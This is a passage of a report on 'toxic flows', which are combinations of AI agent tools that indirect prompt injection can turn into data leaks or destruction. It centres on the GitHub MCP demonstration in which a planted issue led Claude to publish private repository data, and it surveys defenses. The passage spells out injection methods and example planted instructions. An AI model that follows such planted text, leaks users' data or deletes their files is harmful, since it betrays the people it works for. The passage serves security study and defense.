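# Toxic agent flow: tool combinations that let prompt injection leak data from AI agents

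## The GitHub attack that introduced the term

A toxic agent flow, or toxic flow, is a sequence of tool uses by an AI agent in which each step is legitimate but which an attacker can trigger with planted text to cause harm. People also use the term for the set of tools that makes such a sequence possible. It comes from *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published on 26 May 2025. They showed that a stranger could post a message on a public page of GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, and that an AI agent reading the message would publish its owner's private information.

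### Agents, tools and planted instructions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file or proposing a change to a program. The model only produces text, so another program has to run the tools. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how this works in a code editor. When the user asks about a page on GitHub, the editor sends the model the question and the definitions of all the available tools. The model replies with a request to call one of them, such as the tool that fetches the page. The editor runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either requests another tool call or gives its answer. One short request can therefore lead to many actions that the user never specified.

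The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released it in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through MCP, and GitHub publishes one. According to *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, an article on the German technology site heise, GitHub's server is a separate open-source program, not part of the GitHub platform, and it works on the user's own account. The user gives the server an access token, a credential that GitHub issues for use by programs, and the token determines what the server can reach.

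In indirect prompt injection, instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The weakness lies in how models take in text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, explains that trusted instructions and outside data enter the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and pass through the same network layers. In GitHub's example, the code editor labels the user's request and the tool's output separately when it sends them, but the service that runs the model then combines them into a single text. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the model is "simply predicting the most likely next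 token from the text so far".

The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explained in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that in both cases developers join trusted instructions to untrusted input. Conventional software can be designed to keep code and data apart, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around outside text, label it or warn the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary. Developers also train models to rank a user's instructions above text from elsewhere, which works much of the time but cannot guarantee that an injected instruction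 will fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect separation of instructions and data would leave a gap, because false data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools even when the agent obeys no outside instruction.

### The demonstration

A project on GitHub is stored in a repository, which its owner can make public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, typically a bug report or a request, on an ordinary public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files. The owner decides whether to accept it, but on a public repository anyone can read it as soon as it is submitted.

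Invariant Labs used a demonstration account, so no outsider lost any data. The account had a public repository called pacman, which contained a simple version of the arcade game, and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the user. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner used GitHub's MCP server to connect the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very recent at the time.

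A screenshot in Willison's talk shows that the planted issue was posted on 23 May 2025. It contained no code or encoded text. Its writer praised the project, regretted that the author was not better known, and proposed that the project's front page include a section about the author, drawn from all of the author's repositories, and a list of the author's other projects. The writer added that the author did not care about privacy. A human maintainer would probably have found the message odd and closed the issue.

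The attack took effect only when the account owner gave the agent a task. Invariant Labs described the trigger as a harmless request, such as asking the agent to look at the open issues. The request in the actual run went a little further. AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), an archived copy of the post, shows the user asking Claude to look at the issues in pacman "and address them". That wording gave the agent some reason to act on the issues, and a maintainer who sent it would have expected pull requests, but it gave the agent no reason to open private repositories on behalf of a stranger.

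Claude went through the issues until it reached the planted one, then read the private repositories, which brought their contents into its context, the text the model works from. It wrote the new section about the author and submitted it to pacman as a pull request. Its closing message reported that it had met the request for author recognition and that the change was ready for review. Anyone could read the pull request, even if the owner never accepted it. It disclosed the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, as well as the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The attacker could do all this with a web browser and without access to any private repository.

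By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a user who read every prompt could have stopped the agent when it tried to access a private repository or, later, when it was about to publish. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner answered that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions, though they gave no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, a press report from the following day, found this plausible because people who use agents heavily tire of confirmation prompts. It also noted that a prompt protects only someone who checks the details of the action. The attack thus depended on users approving actions without checking them, as well as on a weakness in the model. According to heise, this assumed a certain recklessness on the user's part, but the assumption was probably not far-fetched.

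Milanta and Beurer-Kellner defined a toxic agent flow as the "use of indirect prompt injection to trigger a malicious tool use sequence". This first definition describes an attack on an agent. Their post also said that the company's security scanner detects toxic agent flows, and credited the scanner with finding the GitHub case.

### An architectural problem

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner begin the post by announcing a critical vulnerability in GitHub's official MCP server, but later write that the server's code has no flaw and that the problem is "a fundamental architectural issue". The two statements are in tension, and the sequence of calls supports the second. The server first returned the text of a public issue, then returned private files, and finally opened a pull request in one of the user's repositories. The user's token permitted every call. The harm came from the order in which the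 agent made the calls, and it occurred because the agent was following the attacker's instructions.

This set the case apart from tool poisoning, an attack Invariant Labs had described earlier, in which the tools themselves are compromised. Here the user could have vetted every tool and still lost the data. Security specialists have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who doesn't. Several commenters used the term in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, which drew many comments within two days of the post.

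Milanta and Beurer-Kellner concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching its server, and that whoever builds or runs the whole agent has to solve it. They did not expect better model training to be enough either, because a fairly simple attack text had worked on a model they regarded as highly aligned. The NCSC later took a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which called language models "inherently confusable" and advised designers to limit a system's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

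One Hacker News commenter, kiitos, said GitHub's server was "definitely at fault" because it allowed a single session to mix public and private repositories. Another replied that these were separate tool calls and asked how the server could know they were connected. A third suggested that the server could at least ask the user before the model wrote to a public repository. The criticism has some merit, because all the calls in the demonstration went through one server, which could in principle have tracked them. No single server could do this if an agent read private data through one server and published it through another, the arrangement that had worried Willison before. Commenting in *GitHub MCP Exploited* on the day of the post, Willison expressed surprise that GitHub's server alone supplied all three ingredients of what he called the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to malicious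 instructions and a way to send information out. He did not know what the best fix was.

Invariant Labs also claimed that the attack works on any agent using GitHub's server, whatever the model. Its post publishes only one run, with one model in one application, and gives no success rate, so the broader claim rests on its reasoning about architecture. A GitHub researcher added some support that summer by misleading GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 through the output of tools, though the models often ignored the planted instructions at first and the researcher had to work on the phrasing.

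### The objection about access tokens

The most common complaint was that the user had caused the problem by giving the agent too powerful a token. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that give access only to chosen repositories. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir wrote that the attack would have failed if the token had covered only the pacman repository, and that anyone giving a credential to a language model should assume it may do whatever the credential allows. Another commenter, mirzap, refused to call the case an exploit. The security blog flyingpenguin made the same argument more scornfully in *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*. It listed what the attack required, including an overly broad token and a user who had turned off the confirmation prompts or approved them without reading them. It concluded that Invariant Labs had presented a misconfiguration as a vulnerability to sell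 monitoring tools.

The critics were right about the demonstration. An agent that cannot open private repositories cannot leak them, and Invariant Labs itself recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need. Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people issue them and trust the model because they want general agents without having to grant access one repository at a time. The post states that token permissions give some protection but are rigid and limit what the agent can do. If a developer's task involves both a private and a public project, the agent needs access to both, so even the narrowest workable token permits the leak.

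Other commenters gave a more ordinary reason why people don't follow the critics' advice, though it doesn't refute the critics. One imagined a user who faces twenty or thirty separate permission settings, gives up, and creates a token with access to everything. Another replied that exactly this had happened to them. A third had set up a second GitHub account just to limit Google's coding agent Jules to certain repositories, before someone pointed out a settings page that does this.

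A narrow token also does not stop the injection itself. It limits what the attacker can gain, but the agent remains just as easy to steer within the permitted repository. Beurer-Kellner preferred to restrict what the agent may do with a broad token at runtime, for instance by limiting it to one repository per session. His company was selling a product that did this, which is a reason to look for independent support for his argument.

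### GitHub's response

GitHub seems never to have answered the post publicly. DevClass reported no comment from the company. Herkos, a project that makes an audit tool for agents, later looked for a reply while preparing its case study *Exfil through an approved tool* and found none. According to the study, in August 2025 a member of the public filed a report reproducing the attack as issue 844 on the server's page, and it went stale without an official answer.

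On 13 August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted version of the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys and, by default, block any it found. GitHub said the feature would help against prompt injection but acknowledged that it would not stop leaks of other data. Such data includes salaries, planned moves and repository names. GitHub also recommended using tokens with the fewest possible privileges, as the critics had in May.

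A second set of changes was more relevant to the attack. On 10 December 2025 GitHub (2025) introduced Lockdown mode, an optional setting that withholds content in public repositories if the content's author lacks push access, the right to change the project's files directly. With the setting on, an agent that tries to read an outsider's issue gets an error. A user had already proposed such a filter by the time of the DevClass report in May, which called the idea interesting but crude because it would also hide many useful contributions from outsiders. In the same release GitHub began removing invisible characters and other concealed text from issues by default. Invariant Labs had written its issue in visible text, so this measure would not have removed it. Neither announcement mentions Invariant Labs or the May demonstration.

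GitHub has since built a finer filter into Agentic Workflows, its own system for running agents on repositories. GitHub Next, the company's research group, states in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter cannot yet prevent leaks between repositories. In Levi's *GitLost* (2026), the security company Noma reported such a leak, which again began with a public issue.

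The May 2025 attack appears to have no CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. Herkos found none and attributed this to Invariant Labs having framed the attack as an architectural problem, with no server bug to patch. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), a list of known flaws in GitHub's server, has one entry, which concerns a different flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), the record in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 26 June 2026 and describes a bug in Lockdown mode. When several people shared one server, it ran everyone's Lockdown queries with the first person's credentials. GitHub fixed the bug in version 1.1.2.

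## What counts as a toxic flow, and who uses the term

Invariant Labs originally defined a toxic agent flow as an attack. That definition does not suit a scanner, which usually examines a computer that nobody has attacked. The company's *Issue Code Reference*, a guide to the problems its scanner reports, instead defines a toxic flow as a threat that arises when an attacker could combine several individually benign tools in a malicious way. A user can have a toxic flow in this sense for years without being attacked. It exists even if the model nearly always ignores planted instructions, because the definition depends on the tools, not the model.

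Snyk, the security company that bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, later published a narrower definition. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a point where the data gets out. An attack that only made an agent delete its user's files would not count, because no data would leave. Snyk uses the term more broadly in its ebook *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, which says toxic flows can end in "data exfiltration or unsafe changes". Invariant Labs' original post also listed malicious code execution as a possible outcome.

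The scanner guide's meaning is the most useful because it covers damage as well as leaks and lets people look for the danger in advance. The rest of this report uses the term in that sense. An attack occurs when someone triggers a toxic flow.

### Data leaks and destruction

The scanner guide describes two types of toxic flow. A data leak toxic flow (TF001) needs an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool. An untrusted content tool returns output that an attacker may have written, such as the text of a web page. A private data tool brings the user's private data into the agent's context, for instance by reading a file on the user's computer. A public sink tool can send information to a place the attacker can read, even if that place isn't public. Invariant Labs gives the examples of sending a WhatsApp message and writing to a public repository.

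In the GitHub attack, the tool that read issues brought in the untrusted content, the tool that read repository files brought in the private data, and the tool that opened pull requests was the public sink.

Developers may add the tool that completes a toxic flow for an unrelated reason. Snyk describes an assistant that reads issues and looks up files in a repository. It can also send web requests to any address, because the team needs this for testing. An attacker files an issue and claims in it that a complicated bug can only be diagnosed if someone collects the project's configuration files and sends them to a certain address. The agent may treat this as a thorough bug report.

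A destructive toxic flow (TF002) needs only an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool, one that can do irreversible damage such as deleting files or sending money. The attacker does not need to see the user's data, so keeping secrets from the agent does not prevent this attack.

One tool can play several roles. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs any command on the user's computer. It can download a page containing planted instructions, read a configuration file containing access keys, and upload the file to the attacker's server, so an agent needs no other tool for a complete data leak flow.

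Email comes close to this. A tool that reads an inbox brings in both text from strangers and the user's private correspondence, so the agent only needs a way to send messages. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an attacker emailing an assistant and asking it to forward its user's password reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant that obeyed would carry out both types of flow, leaking the messages and then destroying the user's copies.

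Some harms don't fit either type well. Zhao and colleagues sketch an attack in which a message in a shared chat channel leads an agent to add a line to a file that runs whenever the user opens a new command-line session. The line downloads and runs the attacker's program. At that point the agent has not leaked or deleted anything, and the user could undo the change by removing the line, but the attacker can run programs on the computer. A scanner might label the file-writing tool destructive because it can also overwrite files, but that warning would be about a smaller danger than an attacker running programs.

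### Related terms

Indirect prompt injection gets the attacker's instructions into the agent, and the toxic flow determines what those instructions can achieve. If an agent can only summarize web pages, an injection may spoil the summary but cannot empty the user's inbox. Early coverage did not separate the two, and the DevClass headline called the GitHub case a "prompt injection vulnerability". Willison complained that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something embarrassing. Developers who make that mistake often conclude that the problem doesn't concern them.

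In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Invariant Labs gives this attack separate codes from toxic flows in its guide. The company advises users to deactivate a tool immediately if its description contains an injection. A toxic flow involves no bad tool to remove, so the user has to restrict or give up one that works as intended.

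The best-known related concept is the lethal trifecta, which Willison defined more fully in the essay of 16 June 2025. Its three elements closely match the three tools in a data leak flow. Willison's idea of external communication is a little broader because it includes showing the user a link to click, whereas in a data leak flow the agent sends the information itself.

The lethal trifecta does not cover destructive flows. Suppose an agent reads public web pages and can delete files, but has no private data and cannot send anything out. It lacks the full trifecta, but a planted instruction could still make it wipe a disk. Invariant Labs (2025) therefore called the trifecta "one particular instance" of the dangers that agents face while running. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* covers destructive flows by changing the trifecta's third element to autonomous action without approval,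 which includes deleting issues and posting spam comments as well as leaking data.

Zhao and colleagues describe nearly the same concept as Invariant Labs but call it a "parasitic toolchain attack". They assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the model, the application or any MCP server, and can only plant text where an agent will read it. In their main example, a user asks for the latest social media posts about a security conference. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic" by reading a local configuration file and emailing it to an address the attacker controls. The researchers divide the attack into ingestion, collection and disclosure, and define a type of tool for each stage.

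| What the attack needs | Invariant Labs | Willison | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way in for instructions | Untrusted content tool | Exposure to untrusted content | External ingestion tool |
| Something to steal | Private data tool | Access to private data | Privacy access tool |
| A way out for data | Public sink tool | Ability to communicate externally | Network access tool |
| A way to do damage | Destructive tool | None | No separate type |

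Their term always refers to an attack, whereas a toxic flow can be a set of tools that nobody has exploited. The researchers apply their term not only to leaks but also to attacks that run commands or write files on the victim's computer, though they leave the detailed study of these other attacks to future work.

### Who uses the term

The term has spread mainly among companies that make or recommend security tools for agents, and Snyk has done the most to promote it. On 24 June 2025, less than a month after the GitHub post, Snyk announced that it had bought Invariant Labs. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed and that Invariant Labs had begun in 2024 as a spin-off from ETH Zurich. In its announcement, Snyk (2025) credited Invariant Labs with naming "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pulls", in which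 a server changes a tool after the user has come to trust it. The announcement did not mention toxic flows, so Snyk probably did not yet see the term as an important part of the purchase.

On 29 July 2025 Invariant Labs, by then Snyk's research division, released a preview of toxic flow analysis, a method for finding such flows in advance, and shortened "toxic agent flow" to "toxic flow". On 4 August Snyk (2025) advertised the method in a press release under the heading "Snyk's Toxic Flow Analysis (TFA)". The press release listed tool poisoning among the problems the method identifies, although Invariant Labs had distinguished tool poisoning from toxic agent flows in May. Snyk still lists toxic flows among the things its scanner, now called Snyk Agent Scan, looks for.

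The first uses outside Invariant Labs were in reports of the GitHub attack. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025), published the day after the post, attributed the phrase to Invariant Labs ("what they term"). Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues' *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (June 2025) included a "Toxic Agent Flow Attack" in a survey of more than thirty attack techniques. It listed GitHub's MCP server as the target and dated the attack to 2024, a year too early. Its table used the term for a single attack on one product, although Invariant Labs had introduced it for a class of attacks.

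The most prominent adopter is the software consultancy Thoughtworks, which regularly publishes a guide to new technology called the Technology Radar. In November 2025, its entry *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) described the method as still in its early stages and one of several promising approaches. By April 2026, Thoughtworks was calling it "a primary technique", strongly encouraging teams that work with agents to use it, and suggesting Agent Scan as a tool. Both editions of the guide rated the method "Assess", which ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt".

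Both also explained the danger using the lethal trifecta, which leaves out destructive flows. The April edition added that Thoughtworks' teams had seen similar patterns in agent skills, packages of instructions for particular tasks. Its example was a useful-looking skill whose author had hidden instructions in it to steal data. That is closer to tool poisoning, because the skill itself is malicious.

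Smaller companies and projects use the term too. The software company Tessl warns of a "toxic flow" trap in *These aren't the tools you're looking for*. Its example is an attack that the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated on the code editor Cursor, in which a customer's support ticket passes into Jira, a program for tracking work, and a developer's agent reads it there. Tessl writes "We call this Toxic Flow Analysis", using the name of the detection method for the danger itself. Tessl's founder, Guy Podjarny, also co-founded Snyk, so Tessl is not a fully independent adopter. The makers of trustmcp, a rival scanner, list "cross-server toxic-flow" among the features of a premium version that has a waiting list. Herkos, the audit tool project, uses the term in the title of its study of the GitHub attack.

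Academic researchers have mostly not used the term. Zhao and colleagues credit Invariant Labs with exposing tool poisoning but do not mention "toxic flow". They also group Snyk's scanner with methods that look for malicious servers and cannot detect dangerous combinations of benign ones. Snyk had been advertising since the summer of 2025 that its scanner could detect such combinations. Whether or not it does so well, the researchers seem not to have connected their work with Snyk's.

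The standard lists of security risks don't seem to use the term either. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compared threats to MCP with the lists published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, and with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The OWASP categories they discuss have names such as "prompt injection" and "agent goal hijack". They found that OWASP's list for language models does not address attacks that chain several tools together, and that MITRE's catalogue covers actions such as opening files but cannot express attacks that influence a model through text. They were proposing their own list, so they had a reason to stress these gaps.

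Shen and colleagues list 38 threats. They call the combination of individually benign tools that together leak data "Parasitic Toolchain / Connector Chaining", and list indirect prompt injection and data theft through tool output separately. They cite one incident as evidence for all three, which they call the "GitHub MCP Data Heist" and describe as "confirmed in production". By their account, attackers placed malicious files in public repositories in early 2025, and an assistant leaked data from private ones. The incident closely resembles the Invariant Labs demonstration, which used an issue instead of a file and took no data from any outsider. If it is the same case, Shen and colleagues have recorded a demonstration as a real theft.

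## Finding toxic flows in advance and blocking them

Toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs released in July 2025, looks for dangerous combinations of an agent's tools before anyone exploits them. Milanta, Beurer-Kellner and their colleague Marc Fischer considered prompt filters and code scans useful but not enough, because an agent decides which tools to combine only while it is running.

### How toxic flow analysis works

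A program first lists the agent's tools and labels each one by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether an attacker could use it to get data out. The program then builds a flow graph, a map of the orders in which the agent could call the tools. It searches the graph for harmful sequences and gives each a score. Invariant Labs did not explain in the announcement how the program calculates the score or chooses the labels.

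The method can draw on both static information and run-time data. Static information is available before the agent starts work, and includes its configuration, its MCP servers and the definitions of its tools. Run-time data records what agents do. For example, static information can show that an agent has a tool for reading private files, but it takes run-time data to show that the agent opened one just after reading a stranger's message. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) presents combining the two as a way to find dangers early and keep watching for them afterwards.

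Invariant Labs also described the analysis as mitigating prompt injection. The analysis only produces warnings, however, and someone still has to change the agent.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has six tools. Three come from GitHub's server: `issue_read`, `get_file_contents` and `create_pull_request`. The user's GitHub token gives the agent access to public and private repositories. The other three tools come from other servers: `search_emails` searches the user's inbox, `delete_file` permanently deletes files from the user's computer, and `add` adds two numbers. The labels below are an illustration, not output from Invariant Labs' program.

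| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_read` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `get_file_contents` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `create_pull_request` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `search_emails` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `delete_file` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `add` | No | No | No | No |

The two GitHub tools for reading each have two labels because they work on both public and private repositories. An issue may come from a stranger on a public project or a colleague on a private one, and a file may belong to the user or to someone else's public project.

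The agent's three untrusted content tools, three private data tools and one public sink tool can form a data leak flow (TF001) in 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 ways, including those in which one tool fills two roles. The GitHub attack is one of these. The same three untrusted content tools and the agent's one destructive tool can form a destructive flow (TF002) in 3 × 1 = 3 ways.

If the user removes `create_pull_request`, the agent has no public sink and all nine data leak flows disappear. The three destructive flows remain, because a planted instruction could still make the agent delete files. The GitHub attack began with an issue, but removing `issue_read` would still leave four data leak flows and two destructive ones, because the attacker could send the instruction by email instead. Removing a tool eliminates a type of flow only if no other tool can fill the same role.

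Invariant Labs argued that securing an agent means considering the "power set" of its tools, that is, every possible combination. Ten tools have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations, and each additional tool roughly doubles the number. But a program can find out whether a toxic flow exists by checking each of the ten tools once for the four roles, which takes at most 40 checks. This is enough because adding a tool never takes a role away, so if any combination contains a flow, the full set does too. This calculation is not Invariant Labs' own, but it follows from the company's definitions of TF001 and TF002, which depend only on the roles present.

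The graph becomes more useful when some sequences of tool calls are impossible, for instance because a rule stops the agent from sending email after it has opened a private file. Then the order of the calls matters, not only which tools the agent has. A graph could also help rank the flows by danger. Invariant Labs' argument is better as an explanation of why testers cannot try everything an agent might do.

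### From MCP-scan to Agent Scan

Invariant Labs released a preview of the analysis in the scanner MCP-scan. The scanner's code repository dates from April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Snyk later built the scanner into its command-line program. A sample report from Snyk Labs contains a prompt injection error and two toxic flow warnings, one for a possible data leak and one for a destructive action. Since version 0.4, the scanner, now called Agent Scan, has also examined agent skills.

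Agent Scan searches the user's computer for the configuration files of applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. It connects to the MCP servers listed there, retrieves the names and descriptions of their tools, and sends them to Snyk's service, which does part of the analysis. To get descriptions from a local server, the scanner has to start it by running the command in the configuration file, so scanning an untrusted configuration could run malicious code. By version 0.5.0, Snyk had added a consent prompt before each local server starts in an interactive scan.

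Invariant Labs' guide still included the codes TF001 and TF002 in March 2026. Snyk's May 2026 documentation includes a demonstration in which users scan a deliberately vulnerable server with the `--full-toxic-flows` option. The documentation does not mention the two codes and refers readers to a separate list, so the warnings have survived but their codes may have changed.

When Invariant Labs published the GitHub attack, it also promoted a proxy mode for MCP-scan, which checked calls between the agent and its servers as they happened. The May 2026 documentation describes only on-demand scans and a background mode that repeats them at intervals and reports to a company's security team. Snyk also says the scanner does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls. Agent Scan therefore seems to use only the static half of the original method.

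This makes the labels a weak point. The description of `get_file_contents` does not show whether a user's token covers private repositories, so it may be a private data tool for one user but not another. A missing label can hide a flow, and a wrong one can cause a false alarm.

Even a correct warning does not mean an attack would succeed, and many useful agents need all three roles. GitHub (2025) includes repositories, issues and pull requests in its server's default tools, so any default installation with access to a private repository has a data leak flow. A perfectly accurate scanner would warn all of these users, but the warning would not help them judge how likely an attack was.

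No one outside Invariant Labs and Snyk seems to have published a test of how well the scanner finds toxic flows. Under its terms, Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible, so researchers who wanted to check thousands of servers would have to ask Snyk for access to a different service.

### Removing a role

The most direct way to block a toxic flow is to remove one of the roles it needs. Since December 2025, users of GitHub's server have been able to choose individual tools. In one of GitHub's examples, a user loads only `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read` instead of all 27 tools in the two groups they belong to. GitHub promoted the feature mainly as a way to shorten the text the model has to process, but it also improves security, because an agent with only those two tools cannot publish anything through GitHub's server.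 The server's read-only mode has a similar effect, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that about 17% of users turn it on.

A narrow token can remove the private data role. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its server would automatically filter its tool list by the token's permissions, so a narrower token can now reduce the number of tools as well as the data they reach.

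GitHub's lockdown mode targets the untrusted content role by filtering what outsiders write in public repositories. It blocks their issues and pull requests, and leaves out their comments and reviews when the agent reads a discussion. It doesn't change how private repositories work.

Lockdown mode also stops the agent from helping with anything outsiders write. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows suggests turning it off for agents that sort issues, detect spam or compile public reports. The agent in the May 2025 demonstration had this kind of job, working through open issues.

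Lockdown mode, a server-side change, would probably have stopped the demonstration by keeping the planted issue from the model, although GitHub's announcement did not name the tool for listing issues among those the setting affects. Invariant Labs' claim that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by changing its server was therefore too strong for that attack. The claim is more accurate for agents that combine several servers. In the worked example, Lockdown mode would stop `issue_read` from bringing in strangers' text, but the attacker could still use `search_emails`, which GitHub does not control. GitHub also has no equally simple fix for a maintainer who wants an agent to read strangers' bug reports.

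### Rules that follow a session

Another approach keeps all the tools but restricts how the agent can combine them during one session. Invariant Labs published a rule of this kind with its description of the GitHub attack, which lets an agent work with only one repository per session. The rule reports a violation if two calls in a session are both repository actions and the repository's owner or name differs between them.

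In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped the agent when it moved from pacman to a private repository, before the private text reached the model. The user could still work on the private repository in another session without changing the token.

The rule has several gaps. It compares only repositories, so it would not stop an agent from reading a private repository and emailing the contents. It does not prevent destructive actions within the permitted repository. A tool that lists all of a user's repositories may also get past the rule, because the call does not name a single repository to compare. The agent could then publish the names of private projects, which were among the data leaked in the demonstration. The rule also blocks harmless work, such as copying a function from one public project to another.

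A more general approach is to track sensitive data through the session, whichever tool it came from. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) describes SAMOS, which does this with a gateway, a program that all calls between the application and its MCP servers pass through. The tool's developer, or whoever deploys the server, gives each tool two labels. Read confidentiality is high if the tool reads private sources and low if it reads public ones. Write confidentiality rates the places it writes to in the same way. They can also label whether the tool needs certain abilities, such as accessing the network or running other programs.

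The gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call. In Ntousakis's example of the GitHub attack, the agent lists the issues of a public repository, and the gateway marks the session as low. The planted issue then leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, which is labeled high. The gateway refuses the request because private data would enter a session that already contains public content.

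Ntousakis assumes that the tools are honest, as they are in toxic flows. `get_file_contents` is harder to handle because it reads both public and private repositories, so no single label suits it. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report how confidential each repository is or splitting it into one tool for public files and one for private files. With two tools, the gateway could apply fixed labels, but the model would have to choose the right tool. Ntousakis labels tools because labelling individual pieces of data is difficult at scale, but having the tool report on each repository brings back some of that work.

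The thesis does not specify whether a session's level can fall again. Suppose an agent reads a private file and then the planted issue. If reading the public issue resets the session to low, the gateway may no longer detect that the agent has private data to leak. A safer design would keep the session at high and block later writes to public places.

Ntousakis reports that SAMOS can stop the attack while preserving the server's functionality. The evidence is the one GitHub case and does not show how many ordinary tasks the gateway would interrupt. It would probably interrupt some, such as when a developer reads a public bug report and then looks for the cause in private code. Ntousakis acknowledges that people have to write the labels by hand and that two levels may be too few. The confidentiality labels also do little against destructive flows, which can cause harm without moving private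 data.

### Labels in the protocol

SAMOS and toxic flow analysis would both be easier to use if servers supplied reliable labels themselves. Since March 2025, MCP has had optional tool annotations, including four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside entities.

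These hints only partly match the roles in a toxic flow. The destructive hint is close to the destructive tool label. The open-world hint covers both reading a stranger's web page and sending a message to a stranger, so it does not distinguish untrusted content tools from public sink tools. None of the hints identifies private data.

In a blog post of 16 March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote that an application can use tool annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, for instance before a tool deletes files. They also described using annotations in a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, which would interrupt many data leak flows. At the time, no MCP application showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them.

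The maintainers also said that annotations do not help a model resist planted instructions and do not enforce anything. A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only, so applications must distrust annotations unless they trust the server. An annotation on one tool also cannot show how dangerous that tool is in combination with others because, as the maintainers wrote, "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server".

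Dishonest servers matter less for toxic flows than for tool poisoning, because the servers in a toxic flow are legitimate. Missing annotations are the larger problem. Under the protocol, applications should make worst-case assumptions about a tool without annotations, but many servers don't provide them, and applications differ in how strictly they follow this rule.

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed Trust and Sensitivity Annotations (SEP-1913), which would fill some of the gaps. It would let a server label the data a tool returns as well as the tool itself, so `get_file_contents` could mark one file as private and another as public. Within a session, the sensitivity level could rise but never fall, which would avoid the problem that SAMOS leaves unsolved.

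The proposal has moved slowly. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed it as a draft in July 2026. A draft has a sponsor and is under informal review, according to the project's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. The charter's group, which Morrow and Reichel lead, can recommend changes but cannot adopt them. On 26 November 2026, SEP-1913 was not in the project's list of accepted and final proposals.

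The next version of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027. Under the project's new schedule, a proposal must be final two and a half months before a release, so SEP-1913 has until about mid-January. If it misses that date, the next regular release that could include it is in September 2027.

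## How common these combinations are and how often attacks succeed

The main evidence on how common toxic flows are comes from *Parasites in the Toolchain*, which Zhao and colleagues first posted in September 2025 and have since revised. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, then attacked agents that used some of the most popular ones.

### Counting the tools

The researchers collected servers from two public directories, Pulse MCP and MCP Market, and from a list on GitHub. They kept only servers that come packaged to run directly, because they had to start so many.

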